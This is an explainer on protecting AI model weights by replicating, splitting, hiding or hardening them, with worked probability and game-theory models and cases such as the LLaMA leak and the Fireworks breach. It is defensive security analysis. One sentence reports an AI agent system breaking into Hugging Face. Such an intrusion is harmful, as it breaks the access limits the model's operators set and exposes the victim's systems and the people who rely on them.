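# Physical and geographic distribution of AI model weights for security

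## What is being protected, from whom, and by which means

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. A developer produces them in a training run that can occupy thousands of chips for months. Anyone who then has the weights file and enough hardware can run the model. The physical distribution of weights is where the developer keeps that file and the machines that run it. They can be in one guarded building, at several sites or at a secret location. The developer can also split the weights into pieces so that no single site holds a working model. The arrangement affects how easily an attacker can steal the model and whether the developer still has it after a fire, sabotage or a war.

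Almost no studies directly compare these arrangements for AI weights. The evidence is scattered across probability and game theory, Cold War studies of missile basing, experiments on models, a few engineering designs, and attacks on data centers.

### The file and the machines that run it

A language model works by repeatedly multiplying numbers that represent its input by large tables of numbers called weights. Each weight typically takes one or two bytes, so a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each fills two terabytes. In a study of protecting weights from theft, the US research organization RAND (2024) put the most advanced models in the terabyte range, relying on an outside estimate for GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023. Leading developers rarely publish the sizes of their closed models.

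Two terabytes fits on a pocket-sized drive, but it is a lot of data to send over a network unnoticed. At one gigabit per second the transfer takes about four and a half hours, and at ten gigabits less than half an hour. If the outgoing connection is limited to one megabit per second, it takes six months, which is why RAND lists hardware-enforced limits on output rate among the measures for systems that must resist state hackers.

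The file is worth stealing because training a model costs far more than running it. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and estimates that running a model costs under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A thief avoids the training cost and, besides hardware, needs only the architecture, which specifies how the weights fit together. RAND considers the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights because it is much smaller and many more employees need to know it.

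Model weights are fairly easy to guard as a file on an encrypted disk, but harder to guard when the model is in use. The chips need the weights in fast memory close to the processor, because reading them from disk for every token would take far too long. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip of 2023, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a two-terabyte model would fill 25 of them with no room for working data. The operator therefore spreads the model over several servers. Each group of servers can handle only a limited number of users at once, so even before making any decision about security, a developer with millions of customers runs many groups, often in several regions, each with a complete copy of the weights.

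Spreading the weights over 25 chips adds little protection by itself, because the chips are usually in the same building, on the same network and under the same administrators, so someone with enough access can collect all the parts. Encryption only partly solves the problem, since the processor has to work on the decrypted weights. Confidential computing reduces the exposure by using hardware to shield data in use from other software on the machine. RAND calls for it, where available, in systems meant to withstand ordinary state operations.

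Nobody can quickly copy a computing campus or carry it off, as they could the weights, but an enemy can destroy it. A campus needs land, a grid connection, cooling and tens of thousands of chips or more, and it takes years to build. If it burns down, a developer with a copy of the weights in a vault abroad still has the model but may have nowhere to run it at scale.

### Theft, loss and tampering

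Theft means that an attacker obtains usable weights. The original stays in place, so the owner may not notice, and nobody can reliably recall a stolen copy. Loss means that the owner no longer has usable weights or the hardware to run them. Tampering means that an attacker alters the weights, or the software around them, while the owner keeps using the model. The change might add a hidden behavior that a particular input triggers. Computer security has long treated these as failures of confidentiality, availability and integrity, respectively. RAND's study covers only theft, so a site that meets its strictest requirements could still be easy to destroy with a missile.

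A small example shows why the harms pull in different directions. Suppose a developer keeps its weights at one site, and in a given year there is a 5 percent chance that a thief copies them and a 10 percent chance that some disaster destroys the site. The developer now places a replica, meaning a complete and usable copy, at a second site with the same odds, and the two sites fail independently. Loss of the weights now requires both disasters:

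0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01, or 1 percent.

A thief, however, needs to succeed at only one of the two sites:

1 − (0.95 × 0.95) = 0.0975, or 9.75 percent.

The chance of loss has fallen to a tenth of what it was, and the chance of theft has nearly doubled. The figures are invented, but loss becomes less likely and theft more likely for any independent sites where the chance of each is strictly between zero and one.

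Real sites are seldom independent. A common-mode failure is a single cause that defeats several sites together, such as a flaw in software they all run, an insider with access to all of them, or a war. If the same war would destroy both buildings, adding the second replica barely reduces the chance of loss, which stays near 10 percent. Two sites are also usually not equally secure. RAND includes "additional (less secure) copies of sensitive data" in its list of ways to steal weights, and a thief who can choose will target the less secure site.

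With several replicas, the owner can detect tampering by comparing a short digital fingerprint of each file and finding the one that differs. But each replica in service is also another file that an attacker could alter, and the comparison fails if the attacker has altered all the replicas or the program that compares them.

### Four ways to place weights

One option is to keep replicas at many sites, as in the example. Storing each replica as a file on a disk costs little, but equipping every site to run the model costs a great deal. "Dispersion" in the literature can refer to either arrangement, so a claim that dispersion protects a model is hard to assess without knowing whether the sites hold replicas, hardware or pieces of the weights.

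The developer can instead split the weights, or the key that decrypts them, into shares and store these at many sites. In a threshold split, written k-of-n, any k of the n shares can rebuild the whole, but fewer cannot. With a 3-of-5 split, the owner can still recover the model after losing two sites, but a thief who breaks into only two sites cannot. Splitting a key is far easier than splitting terabytes of weights. The protection also depends on how the shares are made. With a proper cryptographic split, too few shares reveal nothing about the secret, whereas cutting a weight file into five equal pieces leaves a fifth of the actual weights at each site. To run a split model, the owner must usually bring the parts together, and the machines running it then hold a replica again.

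Concealment means keeping an attacker from knowing where the weights or the hardware are. Hiding the weights alone can be as simple as putting a drive in an unremarkable safe. A campus that draws as much electricity as a city is much harder to hide, and its builders, suppliers and power company all know about it. Concealment stops working once an attacker learns the location, so it is vulnerable to probing, in which an attacker gathers information about sites and their defenses before committing to an attack.

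Hardening makes a site difficult to break into or destroy even when its location is known. Guards, isolated networks and software that lets employees use the weights without being able to copy them protect against theft, while concrete, underground construction and air defense protect against bombs. Good protection is expensive, so hardening is more practical with few sites. RAND advises developers to centralize all copies on a limited number of controlled and monitored systems.

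A developer could combine these options, for example by running its model at two hardened campuses, storing an encrypted backup at a third, undisclosed place, and splitting the backup's key among five offices. But some options undermine others. Conspicuous guards reveal a hidden site, and every additional site brings staff who know where it is.

### The attackers

How much these measures help depends on who is attacking. RAND sorts attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by the resources and skill behind them, and defines five matching security levels, SL1 to SL5. A system at SL3, for instance, can probably stop attacks of class OC3 or weaker.

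| Security level | Attacker class | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateur attempts | Hobbyist hackers; untargeted mass attacks |
| SL2 | OC2: professional, opportunistic attempts | Skilled individuals; capable groups that spend only moderate effort on the target |
| SL3 | OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Major criminal groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies, well-resourced terrorist organizations |
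| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, in operations that the top states can run more than 100 times a year |
| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | State teams that tailor their research and tools to a single target, which even advanced states do infrequently |

The levels are based on expert judgment. RAND interviewed 32 people from government, the security industry and AI, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies. It collected 38 ways to steal weights, ranging from guessing passwords to bribery, armed break-in and military takeover. Experts then rated, from 1 to 5, how likely a single operation of each class was to succeed with each method against an average technology company. By these ratings, eight of the 38 methods are probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but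 feasible for the state operations above them.

The experts' ratings largely agreed on ordinary digital attacks and weaker attackers, but far less on physical access, recruited insiders, compromised suppliers and the capabilities of states. This disagreement matters for the choice of location, because the number and position of sites most obviously affect the risks from physical access and local staff.

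RAND's experts broadly agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk, but protection against them begins only at SL3, which reduces the number of people authorized to access the weights and requires several people to approve sensitive actions. SL2 has no such protections. More sites generally mean more insiders, though splitting the weights can help if no single administrator controls enough shares to reconstruct them. RAND also warns that companies will have a much harder time in countries whose intelligence services operate against domestic targets, so a developer that moves replicas abroad may reduce its exposure to one state attacker but increase its exposure to another.

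Attackers differ in their goals as well as their capabilities. A criminal may only want to use someone else's model, which doesn't require taking the weights. In LLMjacking, hackers take over a company's paid access to language models and resell it. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that Google's investigators found fraudulent charges above $100,000 in a single day. A state may want a copy of a rival's model, or it may only want to deprive the rival of it. To do the latter, it can use weapons that RAND's scale does not cover, as the strikes on data centers in March 2026 showed.

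### Known cases

In the second International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote that they knew of no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. RAND had already counted at least one irreversible leak of a model that was among the most capable of its time, and arguably two: Meta's LLaMA in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. The statements are compatible if theft means a break-in. LLaMA leaked after Meta had given copies to approved researchers, and the Mistral model leaked through an employee of a customer with early access. In both cases, the developer lost control of a copy it had given to someone else.

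Break-ins at companies that store other people's models have come closer to theft in the stricter sense. TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers* (2024) describes how staff of the security firm Wiz uploaded malicious models to Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP AI Core, escaped from the software compartments meant to separate customers, and reached private models and data. Wiz reported the flaws and the platforms fixed them. Although this was a demonstration by friendly researchers, it illustrates common-mode failure, because one weakness in a shared service exposed the models of many owners.

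According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an AI agent system broke into the company in July 2026. The company found no evidence of tampering with its public models. If the intruder had altered a popular model, the change could have spread to everyone who downloaded it.

The breach at Fireworks AI, which runs models for more than 10,000 business customers, did involve weights. In early October 2026 the company discovered unauthorized use of its internal credentials. On October 24 intruders got in again, this time through an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' development machines. On November 9 the company confirmed that the first incident had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). Greig adds that investigators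 attributed the first attack to a well-known criminal group with financial motives, which would put the group in RAND's class OC3.

It is unclear whether this counts as weight theft. The models were unfinished, and no public evidence shows that the attackers took anything they could run. There is no sign that a frontier developer's weights were involved. Notion, one of the affected customers, had used Fireworks partly to serve open-weight models, which anyone can download.

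According to 林 (2026), in *警惕AI資安風險*, Fireworks first reported that it had detected no access to customers' models or datasets. The company corrected this about a month later. 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, notes that the investigation was still open and might find further damage. State operations can stay hidden much longer. RAND writes that most intrusions by advanced attackers go undiscovered for years, and many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the great majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The small number of known cases is therefore weak evidence that states have not targeted AI weights.

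## Copying and splitting weights: the probability models

Too few cases are known to estimate how often attackers get into sites that hold model weights. Probability models therefore assume a chance of a break-in at one site and calculate the risk across several. The results depend on that assumption, but they show which arrangements help against theft and which help against sabotage, and how much of the benefit remains when the sites share a weakness or a budget. The percentages in the worked examples are hypothetical.

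### Independent sites

Suppose a developer uses n sites, and in a given year an attacker breaches each of them with probability p, whatever happens at the others. If every site holds a replica, the thief fails only when all n sites hold out. Each holds out with probability 1 − p, so

chance of theft = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Let p also be the chance that something destroys a given site during the year. The developer loses the weights only if this happens to all n of them:

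chance of loss = pⁿ.

With five sites and p = 0.1, the chance of theft is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent, and the chance of loss is 0.1⁵, or 0.001 percent.

If the developer instead splits the weights into n parts, all of which are needed to rebuild the model, the formulas for theft and loss swap. With five sites, the chance that a thief breaches all of them and steals the model is 0.001 percent, but the chance that at least one site is destroyed and the model is lost is 41 percent.

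A k-of-n split lies between these extremes. The chance that exactly i of the n sites fall is

C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i sites out of n. A thief needs at least k sites, so the chance of theft is the sum of these terms from i = k up to n. The owner can rebuild the weights as long as k sites survive. Loss therefore requires the destruction of at least n − k + 1 sites, and its probability is the sum from that number upward. In a 3-of-5 split both harms take three sites, and one sum gives the chance of each:

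10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.00856, or 0.86 percent.

The same sums for every possible threshold, again with p = 0.1 (illustrative):

| Sites needed to rebuild the model | Chance of theft | Chance of loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 (replicas) | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.86% | 0.86% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

A single site would have a 10 percent chance of each harm. All three middle thresholds reduce both chances, while replicas and the all-of-five split each reduce one but make the other much higher.

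The developer can choose the threshold to suit the threat. If each site has a 20 percent yearly chance of a breach and a 2 percent yearly chance of destruction, a 3-of-5 split leaves a 5.8 percent chance of theft and a 0.008 percent chance of loss. Raising the threshold to four lowers the chance of theft to 0.67 percent and raises the chance of loss to 0.38 percent.

A 3-of-5 split, in which a thief must breach at least three of five sites to get the weights, reduces the risk of theft only if the thief is more likely to fail than succeed at each site. If each site has a 30 percent chance of being breached, the thief has a 16 percent chance of getting the weights. At 50 percent, the split is no safer than a single site, and at 60 percent it is less safe, because the thief's chance of getting the weights rises to 68 percent. A developer that expects a top-priority state operation to breach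 most of the sites it targets would need a higher threshold, or would do better with one site.

### One flaw that opens every site

The 0.86 percent figure assumes three separate break-ins. Suppose that there is also a 2 percent chance each year that an attacker finds a flaw that opens all five sites at once, perhaps in login software that they all run. In the other 98 percent of years the sites behave as before. The chance of theft from the 3-of-5 split becomes

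0.02 + 0.98 × 0.00856 = 0.028, or 2.8 percent.

That is more than three times the earlier figure. For five replicas, the same flaw raises the chance of theft only from 41 to 42 percent. For the all-of-five split, it raises the chance from 0.001 percent to 2 percent, a factor of two thousand. A common-mode failure adds the most risk to the arrangements that look safest under independence, and no choice of threshold can bring the chance of theft below 2 percent.

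This matters for security spending because the developer gets more from improving the common software than from improving all five sites. Halving the chance of the shared flaw, from 2 to 1 percent, lowers the 2.8 percent risk to 1.8 percent. Halving the chance of an ordinary breach at every site, from 10 to 5 percent, lowers it only to 2.1 percent.

Shared causes also raise the risk of destruction. A 2 percent chance of a war that destroys all five sites raises the chance of losing all five replicas from 0.001 percent to 2 percent. The developer can reduce shared causes by using different software, staff and jurisdictions at each site, although running five different security systems takes more expertise than running one.

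### Five sites on one budget

So far, each additional site has come with the same protection as the first at no extra cost. A developer with a fixed security budget has to divide it. A simple way to represent this is to let the chance of a breach depend on the effort of both sides:

chance of breach = attack effort ÷ (attack effort + defense effort).

Economists call this kind of formula a contest success function. Hausken (2006) applied the idea to companies that invest in computer security while an attacker decides how to divide an attack between them.

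With a defense of 9 and an attack of 1, an attacker steals the weights from a single site with probability 1/10, or 10 percent. If the developer spreads the same defense evenly over five replicas, each gets 1.8, and an attacker who concentrates on one of them succeeds with probability 1/2.8, or about 36 percent. Going from one site to five more than triples the chance of theft, even though the attacker targets only one.

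Under this formula, the attacker does slightly better by spreading its effort across the sites too. An effort of 0.2 against a defense of 1.8 gives a 10 percent chance at each site and a 41 percent chance of getting into at least one. Spreading does better because the formula makes the first small effort against a site the most productive. If both efforts are squared before the division, concentrating gives a 24 percent chance and spreading gives only 6 percent. Both are still worse for the developer than a single site, which the attacker gets into 1.2 percent of the time under the squared formula.

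A further complication is that attackers may not have to divide their effort at all. A bribe paid to a guard in one city buys nothing in another, but a team that has written an intrusion tool can use it again at the next site. If the attacker brings the full effort of 1 to every site in turn, each falls with probability 36 percent. The all-of-five split still holds up well, since the attacker has to win five times in a row:

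(1 ÷ 2.8)⁵ = 0.0058, or 0.6 percent.

The following illustrative figures all use a total defense of 9. The 3-of-5 split raises the chance of theft to 25 percent, two and a half times that of one fully defended site.

| Arrangement | Theft if the attacker divides an effort of 1 equally among the sites | Theft if the attacker brings an effort of 1 to every site in turn |
|---|---|---|
| One site | 10% | 10% |
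| Five replicas | 41% | 89% |
| 3-of-5 split | 0.86% | 25% |
| All-of-five split | 0.001% | 0.6% |

Suppose a saboteur has the same effort available and the same defenses work against destruction. If the saboteur applies full effort at every site, the chance of losing the weights is 0.6 percent for replicas, 25 percent for the 3-of-5 split and 89 percent for the all-of-five split. No threshold on five sites beats the single site against both theft and destruction. The case for a threshold split on a fixed budget therefore depends heavily on the attacker running out of money, people or time between sites.

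Defenders can reuse some of their work too. A developer that writes better access-control software can install it at all five sites for little more than the cost of installing it at one, but it has to pay for guards and concrete at each site. To the extent that protection is software, the budget is less divided than the formula implies. But identical software is also the most likely source of a flaw that would let an attacker into every site, so the savings come with more common-mode risk.

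### Models of blocks and copies

Reliability engineers have studied the same conflict for ordinary data. *Data survivability vs. security in information systems* (Levitin, Hausken and colleagues, 2012) models an owner who divides information into blocks and stores them separately. The information is usable only to someone who has every block, so more blocks make theft harder. More copies of each block protect against destruction. The owner decides how many blocks and copies to make and where to store them, aiming to prevent theft and destruction while keeping costs down.

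Such a model has no single best answer, because a layout that makes theft less likely can make loss more likely. Suppose six sites each hold one copy of one block, and a thief and a disaster each have a 10 percent chance of succeeding at any given site. A thief needs at least one copy of every block, while the owner loses the data if all copies of any block are destroyed. With three blocks in two copies each, the chance of theft is (1 − 0.9²)³, or 0.69 percent, and the chance of loss is 1 − (1 − 0.1²)³, or 3.0 percent. With two blocks in three copies each, the chance of theft is 7.3 percent and the chance of loss is 0.2 percent.

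The 2012 model therefore looks for non-dominated solutions, meaning layouts that the owner cannot improve on one aim without doing worse on another. It searches for them with a genetic algorithm, a program that repeatedly combines and varies the best layouts found so far. The owner then chooses among these layouts according to how bad theft would be compared with loss. The study demonstrated the method on two general examples, neither about AI.

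A threshold split does better on the same six sites because it doesn't require every piece. A 4-of-6 split has a 0.13 percent chance of theft and a 1.6 percent chance of loss, which beats three blocks in two copies on both measures. A 3-of-6 split also beats two blocks in three copies on both. Copying whole blocks is simpler, but a saboteur who destroys every copy of one block makes all the surviving blocks useless.

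Work on cloud computing shows how much the assumption of independence matters. Cloud providers run virtual machines, which are simulated computers, for many customers on the same physical server. An attacker can rent machines from the same provider, wait for some of them to land on the victim's servers, and read data through leaks in the shared hardware. Levitin, Xing and Dai (2017), in *Optimal data partitioning in cloud computing system with random server assignment*, asked how many blocks a customer should use against this attack. The provider places the customer's k blocks and the attacker's m machines at random on n servers. The attacker needs a machine on every server that holds a block, as well as a working method of reading the data, so

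chance of theft = v × p(n, k, m),

where v is the chance that the method works and p(n, k, m) the chance that the attacker's machines cover all the servers that hold blocks. With 30 servers and 30 attack machines, the formula for p gives 64 percent if the customer leaves the data whole and 41 percent if there are two blocks.

The model assumes that all the servers have the same protection, so a method that works on one works on all. Splitting therefore helps only by making the servers harder to cover. If v is 10 percent and the attacker has covered every server, the chance of theft is 10 percent whether there are two blocks or twenty. If the attacker instead had an independent 10 percent chance of breaching each server, placing blocks on five different servers would reduce the chance of theft to 0.001 percent.

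Levitin, Xing and Dai then chose the number of blocks that minimized the customer's costs plus the expected damage from theft, with the damage set at 10,000 times the cost of one virtual machine. As the attacker rents more machines, the best number of blocks rises at first, then falls once an extra block costs more than it saves in expected damage. Against a large enough attack, the customer should not split the data at all. They also considered an attacker who sees the number of blocks and chooses the most profitable response. When v is low, the customer can add enough blocks to make the attack unprofitable. With 30 servers, the attacker either stays away or rents 100 machines, the most the model allows.

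Xing and Levitin (2017), in *Balancing theft and corruption threats by data partition in cloud system*, kept the random placement but treated break-ins at different servers as independent. They also added corruption, where an attacker who damages any one block makes all the data useless. Using more blocks therefore makes theft less likely but corruption more likely. They calculated the number of blocks that minimizes the chance of theft while keeping the chance of corruption under a chosen limit, for both a known and an uncertain number of attack machines.

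In a simplified version with one block per site, each extra block always makes theft less likely, so the owner should use as many blocks as the limit on corruption allows. Suppose an attacker corrupts a given site with probability 2 percent and steals from it with probability 10 percent, and the owner will accept at most a 5 percent chance of corruption. Two blocks give a 4.0 percent chance of corruption and three give 5.9 percent, so the owner should stop at two, with a 1 percent chance of theft. A slightly looser limit of 6 percent would allow a third block and cut the chance of theft to 0.1 percent. The best number of blocks is therefore sensitive to a limit that the owner has to set by judgment.

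The cloud models fit an AI developer only loosely. A cloud customer's blocks end up in random locations, whereas a developer chooses its sites and an attacker can search for them. Both models also assume that an incomplete set of blocks is worthless, and whether that holds for neural networks is an open question. For model weights, the models are most useful for showing that an analyst must first decide whether one break-in makes the next one easier, because that assumption can change the result by a factor of thousands.

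### How to make the shares

The threshold formulas hold only if fewer than k shares are worthless to a thief, which depends on the method of splitting.

In *How to Share a Secret*, Shamir (1979) described the same conflict between theft and loss for encryption keys. He proposed a threshold split with n = 2k − 1, such as 3-of-5. A 3-of-5 split keeps the key secret and recoverable even after two shares are lost and two of the remaining three have leaked.

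The method relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line. Suppose that the secret is 7 and the owner wants a 2-of-3 split. The owner picks a random number, say 3, and uses it as the slope of the line 7 + 3x. All the arithmetic wraps around at 11, like the hours on an 11-hour clock, so that 13 becomes 2 and 16 becomes 5. The three sites receive the values of the line at x = 1, 2 and 3:

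- Site 1: 7 + 3 = 10
- Site 2: 7 + 6 = 13, which becomes 2
- Site 3: 7 + 9 = 16, which becomes 5

Someone with the shares of sites 1 and 2 can subtract to find the slope: 2 − 10 = −8, which is 3 on the clock. Subtracting that slope from 10 gives the secret, 7. A thief who has only the 10 learns nothing about the secret. A secret of 4 with a slope of 6 would also have produced 10, as would a secret of 0 with a slope of 10. Each of the eleven possible secrets has exactly one slope that fits, and the owner picked the slope at random, so all eleven remain equally likely no matter how much computing power the thief has. For a 3-of-5 split, the owner uses a parabola with two random numbers, because it takes three points to determine a parabola.

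To share a large file this way, the owner breaks it into short blocks and treats each block as a secret. The drawback is that every share is as large as the file itself, so five shares of a two-terabyte model take up ten terabytes, as much as five replicas. Shares must be this large in any method that reveals nothing even to a thief with unlimited computing power.

Rabin (1989), in *Efficient Dispersal of Information for Security, Load Balancing, and Fault Tolerance*, found a way to make the pieces much smaller. In the example, both the 7 and the 3 are now part of the file, and the owner adds no random number. The sites receive the same values as before, 10, 2 and 5, and any two of them still determine the line. The line now encodes two numbers from the file instead of one, so each piece is half the size of the file. In general, a file of length L yields pieces of length L/k, and n of them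 take up n/k times the original space. A 3-of-5 dispersal of two terabytes needs 3.3 terabytes in total.

The saving reduces secrecy. Someone who holds only the 10 now knows that the two numbers add up to 10 on the clock, which leaves 11 of the original 121 possible pairs. Using the same transformation throughout a file can also leave the file's patterns visible in the pieces, as Kapusta and Memmi (2017) explain in their survey, *Data protection by means of fragmentation in various different distributed storage systems*. Engineers therefore usually consider dispersal insufficient protection on its own.

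Encrypting the file first solves most of this problem. *Secret Sharing Made Short*, a 1993 conference paper by Krawczyk, combined the two methods. The owner encrypts the file with a random key, disperses the encrypted file by Rabin's method, and splits only the key by Shamir's. Each site gets one piece of the encrypted file and one share of the key. The owner can rebuild both from any k sites and decrypt the file. A thief who has broken into fewer than k sites has no information about the key, and the encrypted pieces are useless without it. This guarantee is weaker than Shamir's because it assumes the encryption is too hard to break, but almost all computer security relies on the same assumption. For a database stored on five servers, any three of which can rebuild it, Krawczyk calculated that the method needs 66 percent extra storage, compared with 400 percent for ordinary secret sharing.

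*Optimal Computational Secret Sharing* (Aureliano, Cohen and D'Oliveira, 2025) reduces the share size slightly further by spreading the key more efficiently, and proves that no smaller shares are possible under reasonable assumptions about the encryption. In its 2-of-3 example, with a 1,024-bit secret and a 256-bit key, each share takes 1,024 bits with Shamir's method, 768 with Krawczyk's and 640 with the new one. For model weights the saving would be negligible, about 21 bytes per site out of two-thirds of a terabyte in a 3-of-5 split.

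A simpler variant is to store complete encrypted copies at the sites and split only the key. For a two-terabyte model with a 32-byte key and a threshold of three out of five, the storage requirements compare as follows.

| Method | Storage per site | Total | What a thief learns from one or two sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicas | 2 TB | 10 TB | The whole model |
| Shamir's secret sharing | 2 TB | 10 TB | Nothing |
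| Rabin's dispersal | 0.67 TB | 3.3 TB | Partial information about the weights |
| Krawczyk's method | 0.67 TB + 32 bytes | 3.3 TB | Nothing, if the encryption holds |
| Encrypted replicas with a split key | 2 TB + 32 bytes | 10 TB | Nothing, if the encryption holds and the key stays secret |

Ten terabytes of disk space is a minor expense for a company that trains such a model, so storage alone would rarely determine which scheme it chooses. The small size of the key is a bigger advantage, because a developer can keep its shares in many more places than could hold the weights. Suppose the developer stores three encrypted replicas and puts shares of the key in nine other locations, any five of which can rebuild it. If each location has a 10 percent chance of loss and a 10 percent chance of theft, the chance of losing the key is 0.09 percent and the chance of losing all three replicas is 0.1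 percent, for a total chance of loss of about 0.19 percent. A thief needs an encrypted replica as well as five shares of the key, and has about a 0.02 percent chance of getting them. Both the loss and theft figures are well below the 0.86 percent for the 3-of-5 split.

The weak point is the key. *Revisiting Shared Data Protection Against Key Exposure* (2019) points out that a key can leak through theft, bribery or coercion, however strong the encryption. The owner also has to rebuild the key whenever it decrypts the weights, and someone could copy the key then. If the encrypted file is replicated, a thief with the key needs only one replica. With Krawczyk's method, the thief would also have to collect three pieces of the encrypted file to recover all of it. All-or-nothing encryption goes further by making every part of the encrypted file necessary for reading any of it, so even someone with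 the key learns nothing from an incomplete file. IBM's commercial cloud storage already combines an all-or-nothing transformation with redundant pieces, according to Kapusta and Memmi.

### Keeping the shares safe over time

The yearly percentages assume that the developer starts each year with every copy intact. If a fire destroys one copy, the developer can replace it from the others, but only after noticing the loss. So Altman and Landau (2019), who model the long-term preservation of digital collections, treat checking and repairing copies as choices, along with their number and distribution. With five copies, a 10 percent yearly risk at each site and yearly repairs, the chance of losing every copy within ten years is about 0.01 percent. If nobody checks or repairs the copies in that time, it is 12 percent.

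The risk of theft accumulates in a similar way. Over ten years, an attacker with a 10 percent yearly chance of breaching a site has a 65 percent chance of getting in at least once. If the shares of a 3-of-5 split never change, the attacker has a 77 percent chance of collecting three of them in that time. Shamir suggested periodically drawing a new random curve through the same secret and replacing all the shares, so that old shares can't be combined with new ones. If the owner does this every year and destroys the old shares, the attacker has to obtain three in the same year, and the ten-year chance of theft falls to 8.2 percent. Renewing shares of a key involves only a few bytes per site, but renewing Shamir shares of the weights would mean sending ten terabytes between sites each time.

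Attackers can also tamper with shares instead of stealing them. In the 2-of-3 example, if site 2 returns 3 instead of 2, combining it with site 1 gives a secret of 6, and the owner cannot tell from the result that it is wrong. Checking the third site's share shows that the three points do not lie on one line, but not which of them is false. Krawczyk described a version that uses digital signatures or fingerprints to recognize altered shares. It recovers the correct file if most sites are honest and there are enough honest sites to meet the threshold. A 3-of-5 split can therefore withstand tampering at two sites. These methods do not protect against an attacker who altered the weights before the owner split them.

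### When the model is running

All these methods protect weights in storage. Threshold cryptography can also partly protect the key while it is in use. The US standards institute NIST (2019) describes schemes that split a cryptographic operation among several components and remain secure even if an attacker controls some of them. But the machines that run the model still need the decrypted weights.

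Suppose a developer runs its model at one site, with the usual 10 percent chance each of theft and destruction, and wants a backup. An ordinary replica at a second site would lower the chance of loss to 1 percent but raise the chance of theft to 19 percent. A 3-of-5 split over five other sites would lower the chance of loss to 0.09 percent and raise the chance of theft only to 10.8 percent. The split backup is clearly better, although nearly all of the theft risk comes from the running site, which the split does not protect. On the same assumptions, a company that serves customers from ten sites has a 65 percent chance of theft before it stores any backup.

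## Games in which the attacker strikes once

The probability models give each site a fixed chance of a breach. But an attacker who sees new guards at one site may go to another, so the risk at each site depends on how the owner has protected all of them. Game theory deals with this by treating the attacker as a second decision maker with its own aims. The simplest games allow only one attack, which suits a commando raid or a missile strike better than a prolonged computer intrusion.

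### Two sites and one guard team

Suppose a developer has hardware worth 6 at site A and hardware worth 3 at site B, in any unit. The developer has one guard team, which stops every attack on the site it guards. The attacker can strike one site. The table gives the developer's loss.

| | Attacker strikes A | Attacker strikes B |
|---|---|---|
| Guards at A | 0 | 3 |
| Guards at B | 6 | 0 |

The attacker gains what the developer loses, which makes this a zero-sum game. If the developer always guards A, an attacker who knows this will strike B and destroy 3. The developer does better with a mixed strategy, in which it chooses the site to guard at random with set odds. If the guards are at A with probability q, a strike on A destroys 6(1 − q) on average and a strike on B destroys 3q. The attacker will pick whichever is larger, so the developer should make them equal. That gives q = 2/3 and an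 average loss of 2.

By the same reasoning, the attacker should strike A only one time in three, even though A is worth twice as much, because the guards usually guard it. Neither side can then improve its result by changing only its own odds, so this pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium.

In a simultaneous game, each side chooses without knowing the other's choice. The choices can be months apart, as *Modeling secrecy and deception in a multiple-period attacker–defender signaling game* (Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz, 2010) points out. In a Stackelberg game, the defender commits first and the attacker sees the defense before choosing a target.

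The developer's loss depends on what the attacker can see. If the attacker can see where the guards are today, the developer's best option is to guard A and lose 3. If the attacker has only learned that the guards are at A two days out of three, the average loss is still 2. John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees this for zero-sum games, and *Information Leakage Games* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2017) applies the theorem to leaks of secret data. The developer can therefore publish its odds as long as it hides each day's draw.

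In many security problems, the order of moves doesn't change the defender's best strategy, even when the two sides value the targets differently. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2017) considers games in which a defender assigns guards or other resources to targets and the attacker picks one target. It reports that if a resource that can cover several targets can also cover any subset of them, every optimal strategy for a defender who commits first is also an equilibrium strategy when both sides move simultaneously. A developer whose resources meet this condition can plan its guard schedule without knowing whether an attacker has been watching. The attacker's strategy may still differ between the two games, according to *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014).

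### An attacker with unknown preferences

The developer in the example knows how much the attacker wants each site. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson, 2007) drops that assumption. In its model, a defender divides resources among locations, and an attacker sees the division and attacks one location. Spending at location i lowers pᵢ, the chance that an attack there succeeds. A successful attack is worth aᵢ to the attacker and causes the defender a loss of dᵢ. The attacker strikes wherever aᵢ × pᵢ is largest, but the defender knows only the probability of each possible value of aᵢ.

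Bier's *Choosing What to Protect* (2005), an earlier summary of the research, also assumes that each dollar spent at a location has less effect than the one before, that no finite sum makes a location perfectly safe, and that the attacker's level of effort is not a factor.

One result is that a defender can protect a location too well. Suppose successful attacks on a major and a minor site would cost the defender 10 and 2, and the attacker's valuation of each is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. An attack on the major site succeeds half the time. If an attack on the minor site succeeds only 5 percent of the time, the attacker chooses the major site with probability 95 percent, and the defender's expected loss is

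0.95 × 0.5 × 10 + 0.05 × 0.05 × 2 = 4.8.

If the defender lets the success rate at the minor site rise to 50 percent, the attacker chooses each site equally often, and the expected loss falls to 3.0. The defender would therefore turn down extra protection for the minor site even if it were free.

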